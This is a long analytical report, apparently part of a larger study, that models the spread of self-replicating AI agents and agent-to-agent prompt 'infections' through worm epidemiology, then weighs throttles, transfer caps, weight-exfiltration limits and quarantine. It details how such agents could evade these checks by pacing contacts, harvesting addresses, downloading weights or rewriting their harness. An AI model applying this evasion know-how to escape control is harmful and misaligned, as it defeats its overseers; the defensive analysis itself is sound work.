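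In 2,250 trials with five language models, success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. A trial counted as successful if the text stayed in the agent's settings, its commands ran after a restart, and the text appeared in the agent's later messages.

They then modelled 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Cleaned agents can be reinfected. The share of infected agents settles at 95% to 97%, depending on the language model. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, it settles at 37% to 58%.

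#### Why the paper has two reproduction numbers

The paper gives two ranges for the reproduction number. The lower range, 2.0 to 4.2, is the number of agents that one infected agent infects in a single cycle, calculated as five contacts multiplied by the success rate. The higher range, 21 to 32, is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, so it covers the whole time an agent stays infected. With 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, that is 20 cycles on average.

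The figure of 21 comes from converting the model to continuous time. If each infected agent infects two others per cycle, the total triples every cycle. In continuous time, new infections start spreading at once, so a growth rate of ln(3), or 1.10 per cycle, produces the same increase. Cleaning 5% per cycle corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.051, and 1.10/0.051 is about 21. Multiplying 2.0 by 20 gives 40 because it skips this conversion.

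Only the higher figures correspond to R as defined earlier. Zhang and colleagues write that any value above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but this isn't true of the lower figures. If each infected agent infected two others per cycle and owners cleaned 70% of all infected agents, the total would shrink by 10% per cycle (3 × 0.3 = 0.9). Palisade's replicas would each produce only 0.33 new copies per cycle, but their number would still grow if nobody removed them.

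The same threshold formula works here, with five times the success rate in place of p. To stop the outbreak, owners would have to clean more than 67% of infected Kimi agents per cycle, or more than 81% of infected Minimax agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, but they showed this only for the cleaning rates they tried. Whether a higher rate is practical depends on how long a cycle lasts. Cycles in the model have no set length in hours, so its results also can't be included in the table of doubling times.

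#### How realistic the forecast is

The model probably overestimates the speed of an outbreak, because it assumes that infected agents meet five agents from the whole population in every cycle. Agents that share a chat would keep meeting the same ones, many of them already infected. The text can also deteriorate as agents pass it on. When each agent had to write out the instructions itself, chains averaged three hops out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 when agents recommended a ready-made add-on. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, since other messages would distract agents and people might notice the requests.

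The forecast is too low in one respect, because its success rate counts only trials in which the text's commands run, and an agent can pass the text on without running them. With Kimi-K2.5, the text spread in 55% of trials, but all three steps succeeded in only 40%.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides a check from measured outbreaks among 30 connected agents. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, far fewer than 21 to 32, partly because a group of 30 soon runs out of uninfected agents. The typical delay between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten steps, which implies an early doubling time of very roughly 9 to 26 steps. Total infections then grew almost linearly, as they did in the Toronto network.

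The spread was also uneven. Of the 318 infected agents across 12 runs, 53% infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The agents that others read most were among the main spreaders. Some of the 53% were infected late, when few targets remained, so the figure overstates how often an early infection would fail to spread. Still, an outbreak that depends on a few main spreaders is more likely to die out early than one in which every copy spreads equally well, but it grows faster if it reaches one of those spreaders.

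### What would speed up or slow down an outbreak

The calculations for Palisade's agents assume that every machine the agents attack is suitable. On the internet, most machines would lack a weakness that the agent can exploit, a good enough GPU, or both. How much this slows the spread depends on how quickly the agent can recognise an unsuitable machine. The table starts from a 54-minute cycle and p = 0.33 on suitable machines.

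| Share of tried machines that are suitable | Doubling time if each unsuitable machine costs a full cycle | Doubling time if the agent rejects it in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 19 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 8 days | 22 hours |

This could slow an outbreak more than any other factor considered here. It also means an agent could spread much faster by choosing better targets, even if it got no better at breaking in.

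#### Uneven targets

Differences between machines speed up an outbreak at first and slow it later. In the Toronto network, success rates ranged from 100% on the easiest machine to 2.3% on the hardest. At the start, a worm choosing a machine at random would have an average success rate of 48%. Once only the six hardest machines remained, that average would fall to 8%, and the doubling time would be about five times as long if cycle length stayed the same. Across the 15 runs, those six machines received nearly a third of all attempts but accounted for only 19 successes.

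An outbreak on the internet would have many more easy targets, so it would slow down later. Early measurements would overestimate its final size because they would mostly reflect the easy targets.

#### Overlapping attempts and limited hardware

Replicas waste effort when they attack the same machine, but this hardly matters early in an outbreak. If 1,000 replicas each pick one of 10,000 targets at random, overlaps waste about 5% of their attempts. With 10,000 replicas and the same number of targets, the waste rises to 37%. Each copy of the Toronto worm reserves its target, which avoids this waste but limits the number of working copies to the number of targets left. By the end of an average run, only 13 machines were left for about 20 copies to attack.

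The number of suitable machines limits the final size of an outbreak much more than its early speed. At a doubling time of 2.2 hours, an agent would take about 29 hours to reach 10,000 machines and 44 hours to reach a million. So if growth stays exponential, a hundredfold error in the estimate of available hardware changes the estimated time to reach all of it by only about 15 hours. Scarce GPUs would slow growth sooner for an agent like the Toronto worm, because once its copies have to queue for a GPU, capturing another weak machine adds a copy but no more reasoning capacity.

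#### Shared findings

When copies share what they learn, they spread faster as their number grows, because each captured machine may reveal a way into others. On five of the 33 Toronto machines, the way in was a password stored elsewhere on the network. The worm had little chance of getting into those machines until one copy found the right password, after which any copy could use it.

The simple equation leaves this effect out because it assumes a constant success rate per attempt. If sharing raises that rate quickly enough, an outbreak can temporarily grow faster than exponentially. The run with the leaked administrator passwords is an extreme example, because one discovery gave the copies access to the whole network. Sharing probably helps less across the internet, where a password from one company rarely works at another.

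#### Better models and new flaws during an outbreak

A slow outbreak would give the agent, or the attacker behind it, time to switch to a newer model. An outbreak that doubles every three days would need about 40 days to reach 10,000 machines, while one that doubles every few hours would run out of machines before anyone released a better model. Qwen3.6-35B produced a working replica in 13% of Palisade's runs, while its predecessor, which has the same number of parameters, never did. An upgrade like that could therefore raise the success rate without better hardware. If a new model raised p from 0.06 to 0.33, the doubling time would fall from 11 hours to 2.2 hours.

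New flaws would also create more easy targets. The Toronto worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines with flaws disclosed after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues note that attackers exploited one of those flaws on real systems within ten hours of its disclosure. An outbreak that slowed after exhausting its first easy targets could therefore speed up again, so a fall in new infections would not necessarily mean that it was ending.

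## Limiting connections and data transfers

Defenders can throttle every machine, limiting how many new connections it may open or how much data it may send in a given time. This can slow an outbreak before they know its cause. In tests, connection limits stopped fast worms within seconds, but they would hardly affect a replicating agent that contacts few machines and succeeds with many of them. Data limits could do more against an agent that carries its own weights, because each new copy requires sending gigabytes of them.

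### Williamson's virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible. A healthy machine connects more slowly, and often to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson's "virus throttle" therefore delays only connections to machines not contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version they built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. It keeps a list of up to five recent contacts and a queue of delayed requests:

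1. A request to connect to an address on the list goes through at once.
2. A request for any other address also goes through at once if the list has room, and the throttle adds the address to the list.
3. If the list is full, the request joins the queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest address, which makes room for one new contact.
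5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections from the machine.

The throttle delays requests instead of refusing them, so a mistake usually makes the user wait a second or two. A program that requests v new connections per second adds v − 1 requests to the queue each second, so the queue reaches its limit of 100 after 100/(v − 1) seconds. A worm that tries 100 machines a second fills the queue in about one second.

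### Tests against real worms

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle on an isolated network against Nimda, a fast worm from 2001, and a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. At 20 contacts a second, the throttle stopped the test worm in 5.4 seconds, close to the formula's 5.3, and let out five connections. At 100 contacts a second, it took 0.9 seconds and let out one. It stopped Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for Slammer's type of traffic stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds, before it made any connections. Published figures for Nimda's speed range from 120 to 400 contacts a second, but the formula gives a stopping time under one second for all of them.

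The delay would slow a fast worm considerably even without the final block. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues put Nimda's speed at 400 new machines a second and calculated that a limit of one per second would slow it 400-fold. An outbreak that took a day would then take over a year, leaving plenty of time to write and install patches.

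Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, worked out the reproduction number R under the throttle. If the machine's user opens no new connections and every machine has the throttle, Williamson's settings give:

R = 100p / (v − 1)

Here p is the chance that one contact infects a new machine. Code Red made about 6 contacts a second, and one in 11,930 infected a new machine. R would therefore have been about 0.002, and the outbreak would have ended almost at once.

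Sellke and colleagues point out that a worm can escape the throttle by making less than one new contact per second, because the queue then never fills. At that speed, Code Red infections would still have doubled about every 2.3 hours, instead of every 23 minutes, and Slammer infections about every 11 hours, instead of every few seconds. So the throttle removes most of a worm's speed but doesn't end the outbreak unless defenders also remove infected machines.

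The tests also kept the throttle out of the worm's reach, because Nimda infected copies of Windows running inside virtual machines while the throttle ran in the Linux system underneath. On an ordinary computer, a program with administrator control could switch the throttle off. The Toronto worm gained that level of control on 70% of its network, so a throttle meant to stop such an agent should run on a separate device, such as a network switch or router.

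### The effect on normal users

Twycross and Williamson installed the throttle on several researchers' machines and got no complaints about slow connections. Early results were also good in a larger trial, which put the throttle on a gateway that many people shared. They then recorded traffic on part of Hewlett-Packard's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the throttle didn't wrongly flag any of it as a worm.

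Ganesh and colleagues warn, however, that the throttle can cause problems for busy servers and file-sharing programs, which legitimately contact many machines. They propose limiting failed connections instead. Each request uses up a token, which the machine gets back if the connection succeeds. A server whose connections nearly always succeed can therefore keep opening new ones, while a worm that tries random addresses soon runs out of tokens.

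Another refinement uses the internet's directory, the domain name system (DNS). Ordinary programs usually look up a machine's name there before connecting to it, but a worm that guesses addresses has no name to look up. A throttle can therefore be stricter with connections made without a lookup. Wong, Bielski and Studer (2005) used recorded traffic from a large network to compare several kinds of limit, and DNS-based limits made substantially fewer errors than the others.

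Both refinements interfere less with users because they target random guessing more precisely, but this also makes them weaker against a program that doesn't guess. Neither limit would slow an agent that looks up a company's web server by name and connects to it successfully.

### Why partial deployment disappoints

The throttle stops infections from leaving a machine, but a machine with the throttle is as likely to catch a worm as one without it. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) calls this a "good neighbor" policy. Owners gain little by installing the throttle unless many others do the same.

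The benefit to everyone else also grows slowly at first. Suppose that a share a of susceptible machines have the throttle and that throttled machines infect practically nobody. Only the remaining 1 − a of infected machines spread the worm, so the early growth rate falls from b to:

b × (1 − a)

Putting the throttle on half the machines halves the worm's speed. With the throttle on 90% of machines, the worm still spreads at a tenth of its original speed, as Brumley and colleagues also found. At that rate, Code Red infections would have doubled every 3.8 hours. A better throttle wouldn't help, because nearly all the remaining infections come from machines without one.

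Partial deployment can still end an outbreak if people are cleaning machines at the same time. The settings Zou and colleagues fitted to Code Red imply that R started at 16. If everything else stayed the same, throttles on about 94% of machines would have brought R to 1.

Twycross and Williamson tested partial deployment of throttles on a network of 16 machines that Nimda could infect. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of them hardly changed this. With throttles on three quarters, the worm infected only about half the machines in the same time, and hadn't reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on all 16, it couldn't spread at all. On such a small network, a few unthrottled copies can probably reach the other machines quickly, which may be why throttling only a quarter or half of them achieved so little.

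The worm's traffic fell more steadily. It dropped by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had throttles, by over half when half had them, and by around nine tenths when three quarters did. Reducing traffic matters for a worm like Slammer, which did much of its damage by overloading networks.

Limiting the rate of new connections at central routers avoids much of the deployment problem. An internet backbone router carries traffic for a huge number of machines, and a limit there slows a worm about as much as installing a throttle on every machine whose traffic the limit covers. A few network operators could therefore achieve what would otherwise take millions of separate decisions. But connections between two machines in the same office don't pass through a backbone router, so a worm that had already entered a company could still spread inside it at full speed.

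### Capping the total number of contacts

Sellke and colleagues propose limiting how many different addresses a machine may contact over several weeks, with no limit on speed. A machine that reaches the cap goes offline until someone has checked it for infection. If the cap is M and each contact has a chance p of infecting a new machine, an infected machine infects at most Mp others on average. The outbreak is certain to die out if:

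M × p ≤ 1

The cap works as well against slow worms as against fast ones, because a slow worm takes longer to reach the cap but can't infect more machines before it does. The cap also works without anyone having to recognise the worm.

For Code Red, the highest safe cap is 11,930 contacts, and a lower cap keeps the outbreak smaller. If ten machines are infected at the start, the average total number of infections is 10/(1 − Mp), which is about 60 with a cap of 10,000 and about 17 with a cap of 5,000. With a cap of 5,000, there is a 95% chance that no more than 27 machines are infected.

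Such caps seemed high enough not to affect normal users. Sellke and colleagues looked at 30 days of outside connections from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About 97% of the computers contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest contacted around 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would have affected none of them. But the data are from 1993, when few people used the web, and a modern computer contacts far more addresses.

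The cap also needs very wide deployment, as Sellke and colleagues acknowledge. Early in the outbreak, an uncapped Code Red machine would make about 518,000 probes and infect about 43 others each day. If one machine in ten had no cap and defenders took a day to clean each machine, R would still be above 4.

The safe cap for a replicating agent is far too low for ordinary use. The table applies the same rule to the success rates from Palisade's tests.

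| Program | Chance that one contact succeeds | Highest cap that keeps R at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with 120,000 susceptible machines | 1 in 35,791 | 35,791 |
| Code Red | 1 in 11,930 | 11,930 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if 1 machine in 100 is suitable | 1 in 300 | About 300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 1 in 17 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if all machines are suitable | 1 in 3 | 3 |

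Even these figures understate the risk, because the cap counts only different addresses, so an agent can attack the same machine repeatedly. If five independent attempts each had a 33% chance of success, at least one would succeed 86% of the time, and the safe cap would fall to one address.

A cap of three new contacts a month is unworkable for an office computer, and even a cap of 300 would probably cut off most people within a day or two. The lower cap might suit a payment terminal or a factory controller, which connects to the same few servers for years. But fixing the permitted servers in advance, which is a form of segmentation, is simpler for such a machine.

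### An agent that looks like a normal user

Each hop in Palisade's chain took 54 minutes. The virus throttle would allow 3,240 new contacts in that time, and the agent needed only one. The agent may have sent that machine many requests, but the throttle would have let them all through because the machine's address was on the list of recent contacts. The Toronto worm was even slower, and each copy attacked less than one machine a day on average. A remote-model agent also connects constantly to the service that runs its model, but that service is a single address too.

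An agent could still trigger a throttle while searching for targets if it tried every address on a network as fast as possible, but it gains little from hurrying. At just under one new contact per second, it could try all 10,000 addresses on a company network in about three hours without filling the throttle's queue. It can also avoid most of the search by reading the addresses already stored in an infected machine's files.

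Ganesh and colleagues exclude worms that collect addresses in this way from their analysis, saying that they are extremely difficult to detect because their behaviour looks so much like normal use. Sellke and colleagues also exclude worms that prefer some targets over others, leaving them for later work. The favourable results for connection limits therefore come from studies of worms that guess addresses at random, and agents are closer to the worms excluded from these studies.

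Balthrop and colleagues state that throttling works only if an outbreak's traffic differs significantly from normal traffic. Fast worms differ in the number of contacts they make, while an agent that carries its model weights is more likely to differ in the amount of data it transfers.

### How long it takes to move the weights

The time needed to send a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

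seconds = gigabytes × 8 / gigabits per second

Qwen3.6-27B's weights are 54 GB, or 432 gigabits. The table shows how limiting upload speed would affect the model's doubling time. It assumes that a third of attempts succeed and that the weights moved at 1 gigabit per second in Palisade's chain, which leaves about 47 minutes of each 54-minute hop for everything else.

| Upload speed of each machine | Time to send 54 GB | Estimated doubling time | Fastest possible doubling time |
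|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 12 hours | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 5 days | 12 days | 3.5 days |

The estimates in the third column are probably too long at low speeds, because they assume that every attempt includes a full transfer. In Palisade's tests, only 27 of 48 attempts got as far as copying the weights. If the other attempts fail before sending anything, the doubling time at 1 Mb/s is about 7 days.

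A cleverer agent could do better still. It might attack new machines while a transfer is running, or have many copies each send a different piece of the file. But every new copy needs 54 GB from somewhere, and if it all comes from existing copies, their combined upload speed limits how fast the population can grow. With n copies that can each upload u gigabytes per hour, and a model of S gigabytes, the whole population can produce at most n × u/S new copies per hour. The doubling time therefore can't be shorter than:

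0.693 × S / u

This gives the last column of the table. The agent could get below these values only by shrinking the model or getting the weights elsewhere, not by choosing better targets, breaking in more reliably or changing how it sends the file.

Slower growth also gives defenders more time. To stop the outbreak, they have to remove each copy within one to two days on average at 10 Mb/s, or 11 to 20 days at 1 Mb/s, depending on how many attempts fail before the transfer. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, which might just be fast enough at 1 Mb/s.

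#### Telling a stolen model from a normal transfer

Defenders may also notice a large transfer. Page reports that outside experts who commented on the Palisade study expected moving hundreds of gigabytes to look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect such transfers in principle, but note that people who work with AI move large models between machines all the time. Their agents also sent the files by several ordinary methods and set up each replica differently, so a defender couldn't rely on one fixed pattern.

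Which of these views is right depends on the machine. An office laptop would rarely upload 54 GB to an unfamiliar address, but a server that trains or runs AI models may do so every week, and an agent that carries its own weights mostly needs such a server. A limit on volume slows the agent without having to identify its transfers, but it also slows legitimate ones.

### Outgoing-bandwidth limits at AI developers

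AI developers can use the same arithmetic to protect models whose weights they don't publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where it stores model weights. If someone tries to send the weights out, the company's security systems should detect the unusual use of bandwidth and can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken through most of the company's other defences would find it very difficult to extract a model before being detected.

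Anthropic's longer report on these measures describes the bandwidth limits as experimental. They were among more than 100 new security controls, most of which followed established practice. The company said that setting the limits had also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It added that developers might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this.

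Anthropic didn't say how low the limits were, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The controls are part of a security standard that covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, among others, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. The standard is written with human thieves in mind, but a bandwidth limit would equally slow a model that tried to copy itself out.

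A model's size helps the defender because larger models take longer to send. At 100 Mb/s, sending the 10,000 GB of weights in a 5-trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter first would let a thief send them in a little over two days.

Developers can't turn off outgoing traffic on the servers that answer users' requests, but they can limit its volume. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, proposes capping the total data that inference servers send out, at a level low enough that even an attacker with complete control of them couldn't extract the weights. This might work because text is small compared with a model. Suppose a group of servers normally sends out 100 GB of text a day and has a cap of 120 GB. An attacker who used only the spare 20 GB, so that users noticed nothing, would need 500 days to send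 10,000 GB, or 125 days for the compressed version. Using the full allowance would cut this to 83 and 21 days, but users would stop getting answers, which would presumably prompt an investigation.

The spare capacity matters more than the cap itself, so a developer whose traffic varies a lot from day to day would get less protection. A service that sends images or video would also get less protection, because its normal traffic is much larger.

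### Where transfer limits do little

Small models weaken all these limits. At 10 Mb/s, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B takes 3 hours to send instead of 12. If the compressed version replicated as reliably as the original, which Palisade didn't test, its doubling time at that speed would be about 9 hours instead of 31. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take an hour to send, though models of that size have so far failed to complete the whole cycle in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

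Transfer limits are irrelevant to a remote-model agent because its files total only about 50 kilobytes. They are also largely irrelevant to the Toronto worm's copies on machines without a GPU, which need only the harness.

An agent can also download the weights from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents did, most often Claude Opus 4.6. A limit on outgoing data doesn't affect this, because the weights arrive as incoming data from a website that many people use legitimately. The shortest possible doubling times in the table also don't apply, because the copies don't have to send the weights themselves.

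Limiting a company's internet connection slows only the first copy that enters. At 10 Mb/s, the weights would take 12 hours to arrive. After that, each new copy could get the weights from a machine in the same building at 1 Gb/s or more. The outbreak inside the company could then double about every two hours. Slowing it further would require limits between the company's own machines, where backups and shared files often need fast connections.

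### Who would have to set the limits

Partial deployment weakens transfer limits as much as it weakens the virus throttle. The fastest possible doubling time depends on the average upload speed of the captured machines, and a few fast ones raise that average a great deal. If 90% of them could upload at only 1 Mb/s but the other 10% at 1 Gb/s, the average would be about 101 Mb/s, and the fastest possible doubling time would drop from 3.5 days to 50 minutes. An agent could also deliberately target the fast machines.

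Limits are most practical where one operator controls many machines. Any computer could spread Code Red, so the central routers were the only such place to throttle connections. An agent that carries its own weights needs machines with good GPUs, and many of the fastest-connected ones are in data centres run by a fairly small number of cloud companies. Gaming PCs with suitable graphics cards are more numerous, but many have home connections that already limit uploads to tens of megabits per second or less.

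Instead of slowing every connection, a cloud company could give each new customer's server a daily allowance for outgoing data and raise it on request, which would leave short bursts unaffected. An allowance of 10.8 GB a day equals a constant 1 Mb/s, so a captured server would need five days to send out a 54 GB model. Customers who serve video or move large datasets would have to ask for more, and an agent that captured one of their servers would inherit the larger allowance. The allowance should therefore depend on the destination as well as the amount. A server that sends terabytes to its owner's storage every night rarely needs to send 54 GB to a machine it has never contacted.

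## Automated detection and quarantine

A throttle treats every machine alike, so it has to be loose enough for normal users. Defenders can be much stricter with a machine they suspect is infected, and can quarantine it by cutting it off from others. This works only if they find infected machines faster than those machines infect new ones. In the early 2000s, researchers built detectors fast enough for worms like Code Red. Defenders have far more time to catch a replicating agent, but the agent can avoid much of the behaviour those detectors looked for.

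### How fast a defence has to react

In their 2003 simulation study *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues examined how well quarantine could work, regardless of which detector triggered it. They varied the reaction time, the blocking method, and the share of the network taking part. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 susceptible machines and 10 probes per second from each infected one. They counted a defence as successful if, in 95% of runs, the worm reached no more than 1% of susceptible machines in 24 hours, which they considered the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure.

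The study compared two methods of blocking. With address blocking, every machine ignores traffic from a list of infected addresses. With content filtering, every machine drops messages that contain a pattern known to identify the worm. If the whole internet took part, address blocking contained the worm when the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering when it was under two hours.

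The gap arises because address blocking has to find each infected machine separately. A machine that infects b others per hour, and stays off the list for a reaction time of τ hours, has a reproduction number of:

R = b × τ

The simulated worm's b was 3.0 per hour, so R reaches 1 at a reaction time of 20 minutes, the same limit found in the simulations. At 30 minutes R is 1.5, and the worm would eventually reach about 58% of susceptible machines. With content filtering, the worm has to be discovered only once per outbreak. It spreads freely until the filter is ready, then stops everywhere. An average outbreak from one machine would take 2.7 hours to reach 1% of the population, though some would reach it sooner.

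The real Code Red grew more slowly than the simulated one. At the measured growth rate of 1.8 per hour, defenders would have had about 33 minutes to respond by blocking addresses, or a little over three hours to respond by filtering content.

Defenders have much less time to stop faster worms. If a worm sends 100 probes per second, they would have to react within 3 minutes using address blocking, or 18 minutes using content filtering, to limit it to 10% of susceptible machines. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering would have to start within 2 minutes.

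These figures are for full deployment, but Moore and colleagues also simulated partial deployment, using the internet's actual routes on the day of the Code Red outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time, filters around the customers of three quarters of all networks still let the worm infect over 25% of susceptible machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic.

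Even when the 100 best-connected providers filtered traffic, about 1.1% of the paths between susceptible machines stayed unfiltered. Over those paths, a worm sending 100 probes per second could double its infections every 2.2 hours. No reaction time could keep it from infecting at least 18% of susceptible machines.

The formula for R also applies to slow agents. Defenders would have to find and block each copy within the survival limits estimated earlier, which range from 3.6 hours for Qwen3.6-27B to about a day and a half for the Toronto worm. Content filtering would allow more time, but only if the copies shared something a filter could match. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that changed its form on every machine could need a separate pattern for each one, and filtering would then do no better than address blocking. An agent that doubles every 2.2 hours would reach about 1,000 copies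 in 22 hours. Defenders with a working filter could take that long to respond, but without one they would have to find and block each copy within 3.6 hours.

### Counting failed connections

A worm that guesses addresses mostly contacts machines that don't exist or don't answer. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, built a detector on this. It assumes that an innocent machine's first contact with a new address succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner's only 20%. A failure is therefore four times as likely to come from a scanner, and a success four times as likely to come from an innocent machine. The detector starts each machine with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 after a failure and divides it by 4 after a success:

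score = 4^(failures − successes)

The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 99, a threshold chosen to catch 99% of scanners while flagging at most 1% of benign machines. Four failures in a row are enough, because each one multiplies the score by 4 and 4^4 is 256.

*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) simplified the method to run on cheap network hardware. The simplified version could block a scanning machine after fewer than 10 attempts. Code Red needed 11,930 attempts on average to find a victim, so a limit of 10 would have kept its R below 0.001. The margin is smaller inside a company, where susceptible machines hold a larger share of the addresses. If they held one address in ten, ten attempts would be enough for R to reach 1.

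An agent that contacts only machines it already knows about, perhaps from files on a captured machine, will rarely fail to connect, and each successful connection makes it look less suspicious. An agent that has to search for targets could still be detected. The Toronto worm began by scanning its local network for reachable machines, which is the behaviour this detector was designed to catch.

Agents still fail often, but later, when they try to break in. Failed break-ins can leave log entries on the target for rejected passwords, malformed requests and crashed programs. A detector could count these entries instead of failed connections. However, it would have to parse the logs of many programs, and ordinary users' mistyped passwords could cause false alarms.

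### Automatic signatures

Security companies have long identified malicious programs by signatures, fixed patterns of bytes that appear in every copy. People used to find these by hand, which took too long during a fast outbreak. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) described a system called EarlyBird that finds signatures in network traffic. It looks for strings of bytes that keep recurring between growing numbers of senders and receivers. A popular web page has many receivers but few senders, while a worm has many of both. Autograph, which Kim and Karp presented the same year, first selects traffic from machines that have been scanning, then looks for the most common pieces of content in it.

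If an agent writes a new attack for each target, these systems have no fixed attack to look for. The copy it installs afterwards varies less, since the weights and most of the harness may be the same on every machine. But encryption hides that content from a network filter, and finding the weights of a popular open model doesn't prove infection, because many people download them for legitimate reasons. Security software on the receiving machine could look for the harness instead, but this works only until the agent changes the harness, as the Toronto worm sometimes did without being told to.

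Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who already automate such changes. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious programs. When a product detected one, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. New signatures used to slow attackers down because they had to rework their tools by hand. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

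People ran that operation, chose the targets and had time to test their tools. A replicating agent on a captured machine would have to do this work with whatever model it carried, and may not know which security products its next target runs. Signatures are therefore likely to work worst against an agent that an attacker prepared carefully before release, and somewhat better against one that has to improvise.

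### Alerts that recipients can check

If machines automatically trust warnings from unknown senders, an attacker could send false ones to make them block harmless traffic. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) solved this problem by having each recipient test the warning itself. Some machines run closely monitored versions of ordinary software, detect when an incoming message takes control of it, and send out an alert containing the evidence needed to reproduce the attack. Each recipient replays the attack against an isolated copy of its own software. If the attack works, the alert is genuine, and the recipient builds a filter to block messages that exploit the flaw.

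The more machines are monitored, the earlier the first alert comes. If one susceptible machine in 1,000 were a detector, a worm that chose its victims at random would hit about 1,000 susceptible machines before reaching a detector. Code Red would have taken about four hours to hit that many, and Slammer less than two minutes.

Vigilante works better than signatures against an agent because its filter is based on the flaw and can block differently written attacks on it. But it covers only software flaws. An attacker that logs in with a stolen password, as the Toronto worm did on some machines, uses the program as intended, so there is no exploit to replay. Each alert also closes only one route, which would have been enough against Code Red but leaves other routes open to an agent that can try them.

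### Temporary quarantine on suspicion

A detector for unknown programs will sometimes flag healthy machines, and it may take hours for someone to check a quarantined machine. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, proposed quarantining every suspicious machine immediately and releasing it automatically after a short time, even if no one has inspected it. They compared this to how health authorities handled SARS, isolating people with similar symptoms until the danger period had passed. Where possible, the quarantine blocks only the suspicious service and leaves the machine's other connections open.

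Suppose that the detector takes d seconds on average to notice an active infected machine, and that each quarantine lasts T seconds. The machine then spends this share of its time in quarantine:

T / (d + T)

Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer, with d = 5 and T = 10. Infected machines spent two thirds of the time in quarantine and could spread the worm only during the other third, so the doubling time rose from about 10 seconds to 30.

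The detector also raised two false alarms per healthy machine per day, which together blocked each machine's traffic for 20 seconds. Automatic release makes the detector usable despite these errors. A company with 10,000 machines would have 20,000 false alarms a day, but only two or three healthy machines would be in quarantine at any moment. If a person had to check every suspect before release, at five minutes per check, the staff would need nearly 1,700 working hours a day.

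On its own, this kind of quarantine slows a worm but does not end the outbreak. Zou and colleagues also simulated a defence that cleaned infected machines after 100 seconds on average, which is faster than any human team could manage. By their formulas, adding quarantine to this cleaning lowers R from about 7 to 2.5, so the worm still spreads.

#### The same quarantine against a slow agent

A ten-second interruption would hardly affect an agent that spends an hour on each target. If a detector needs five hours to notice the agent, each quarantine would have to last ten hours to keep the agent's copies quarantined two thirds of the time. With two false alarms per machine each day, healthy machines would then be blocked about 45% of the time, which no company would accept.

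The detector would have to be much more accurate. At one false alarm per machine per month, a company with 10,000 machines would have about 330 false alarms a day and 140 healthy machines in quarantine at any moment. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would occupy about seven people full-time.

That is expensive but possible, and it lets people inspect every suspect machine before releasing it, so infected machines leave quarantine clean. Zou and colleagues couldn't count on this with Slammer. A detector that takes five hours would then stop an agent with Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the third hop, because that outbreak grows only if copies survive longer than 16 hours. It would still be too slow for Qwen3.6-27B, where the limit is 3.6 hours.

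The larger difficulty may be keeping the staff's attention. On the first day of an outbreak, one or two true alarms would arrive among more than 300 false ones, so the staff would have little reason to expect the next one to be real.

### Signs that an agent is running

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the Toronto worm no means of hiding, and defenders could look for several signs of it. Its copies made regular contact over unusual network ports, added new login keys to the machines they captured, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. The researchers warn that these signs are specific to their prototype. A later worm could use its administrator control to clean the records and imitate normal traffic.

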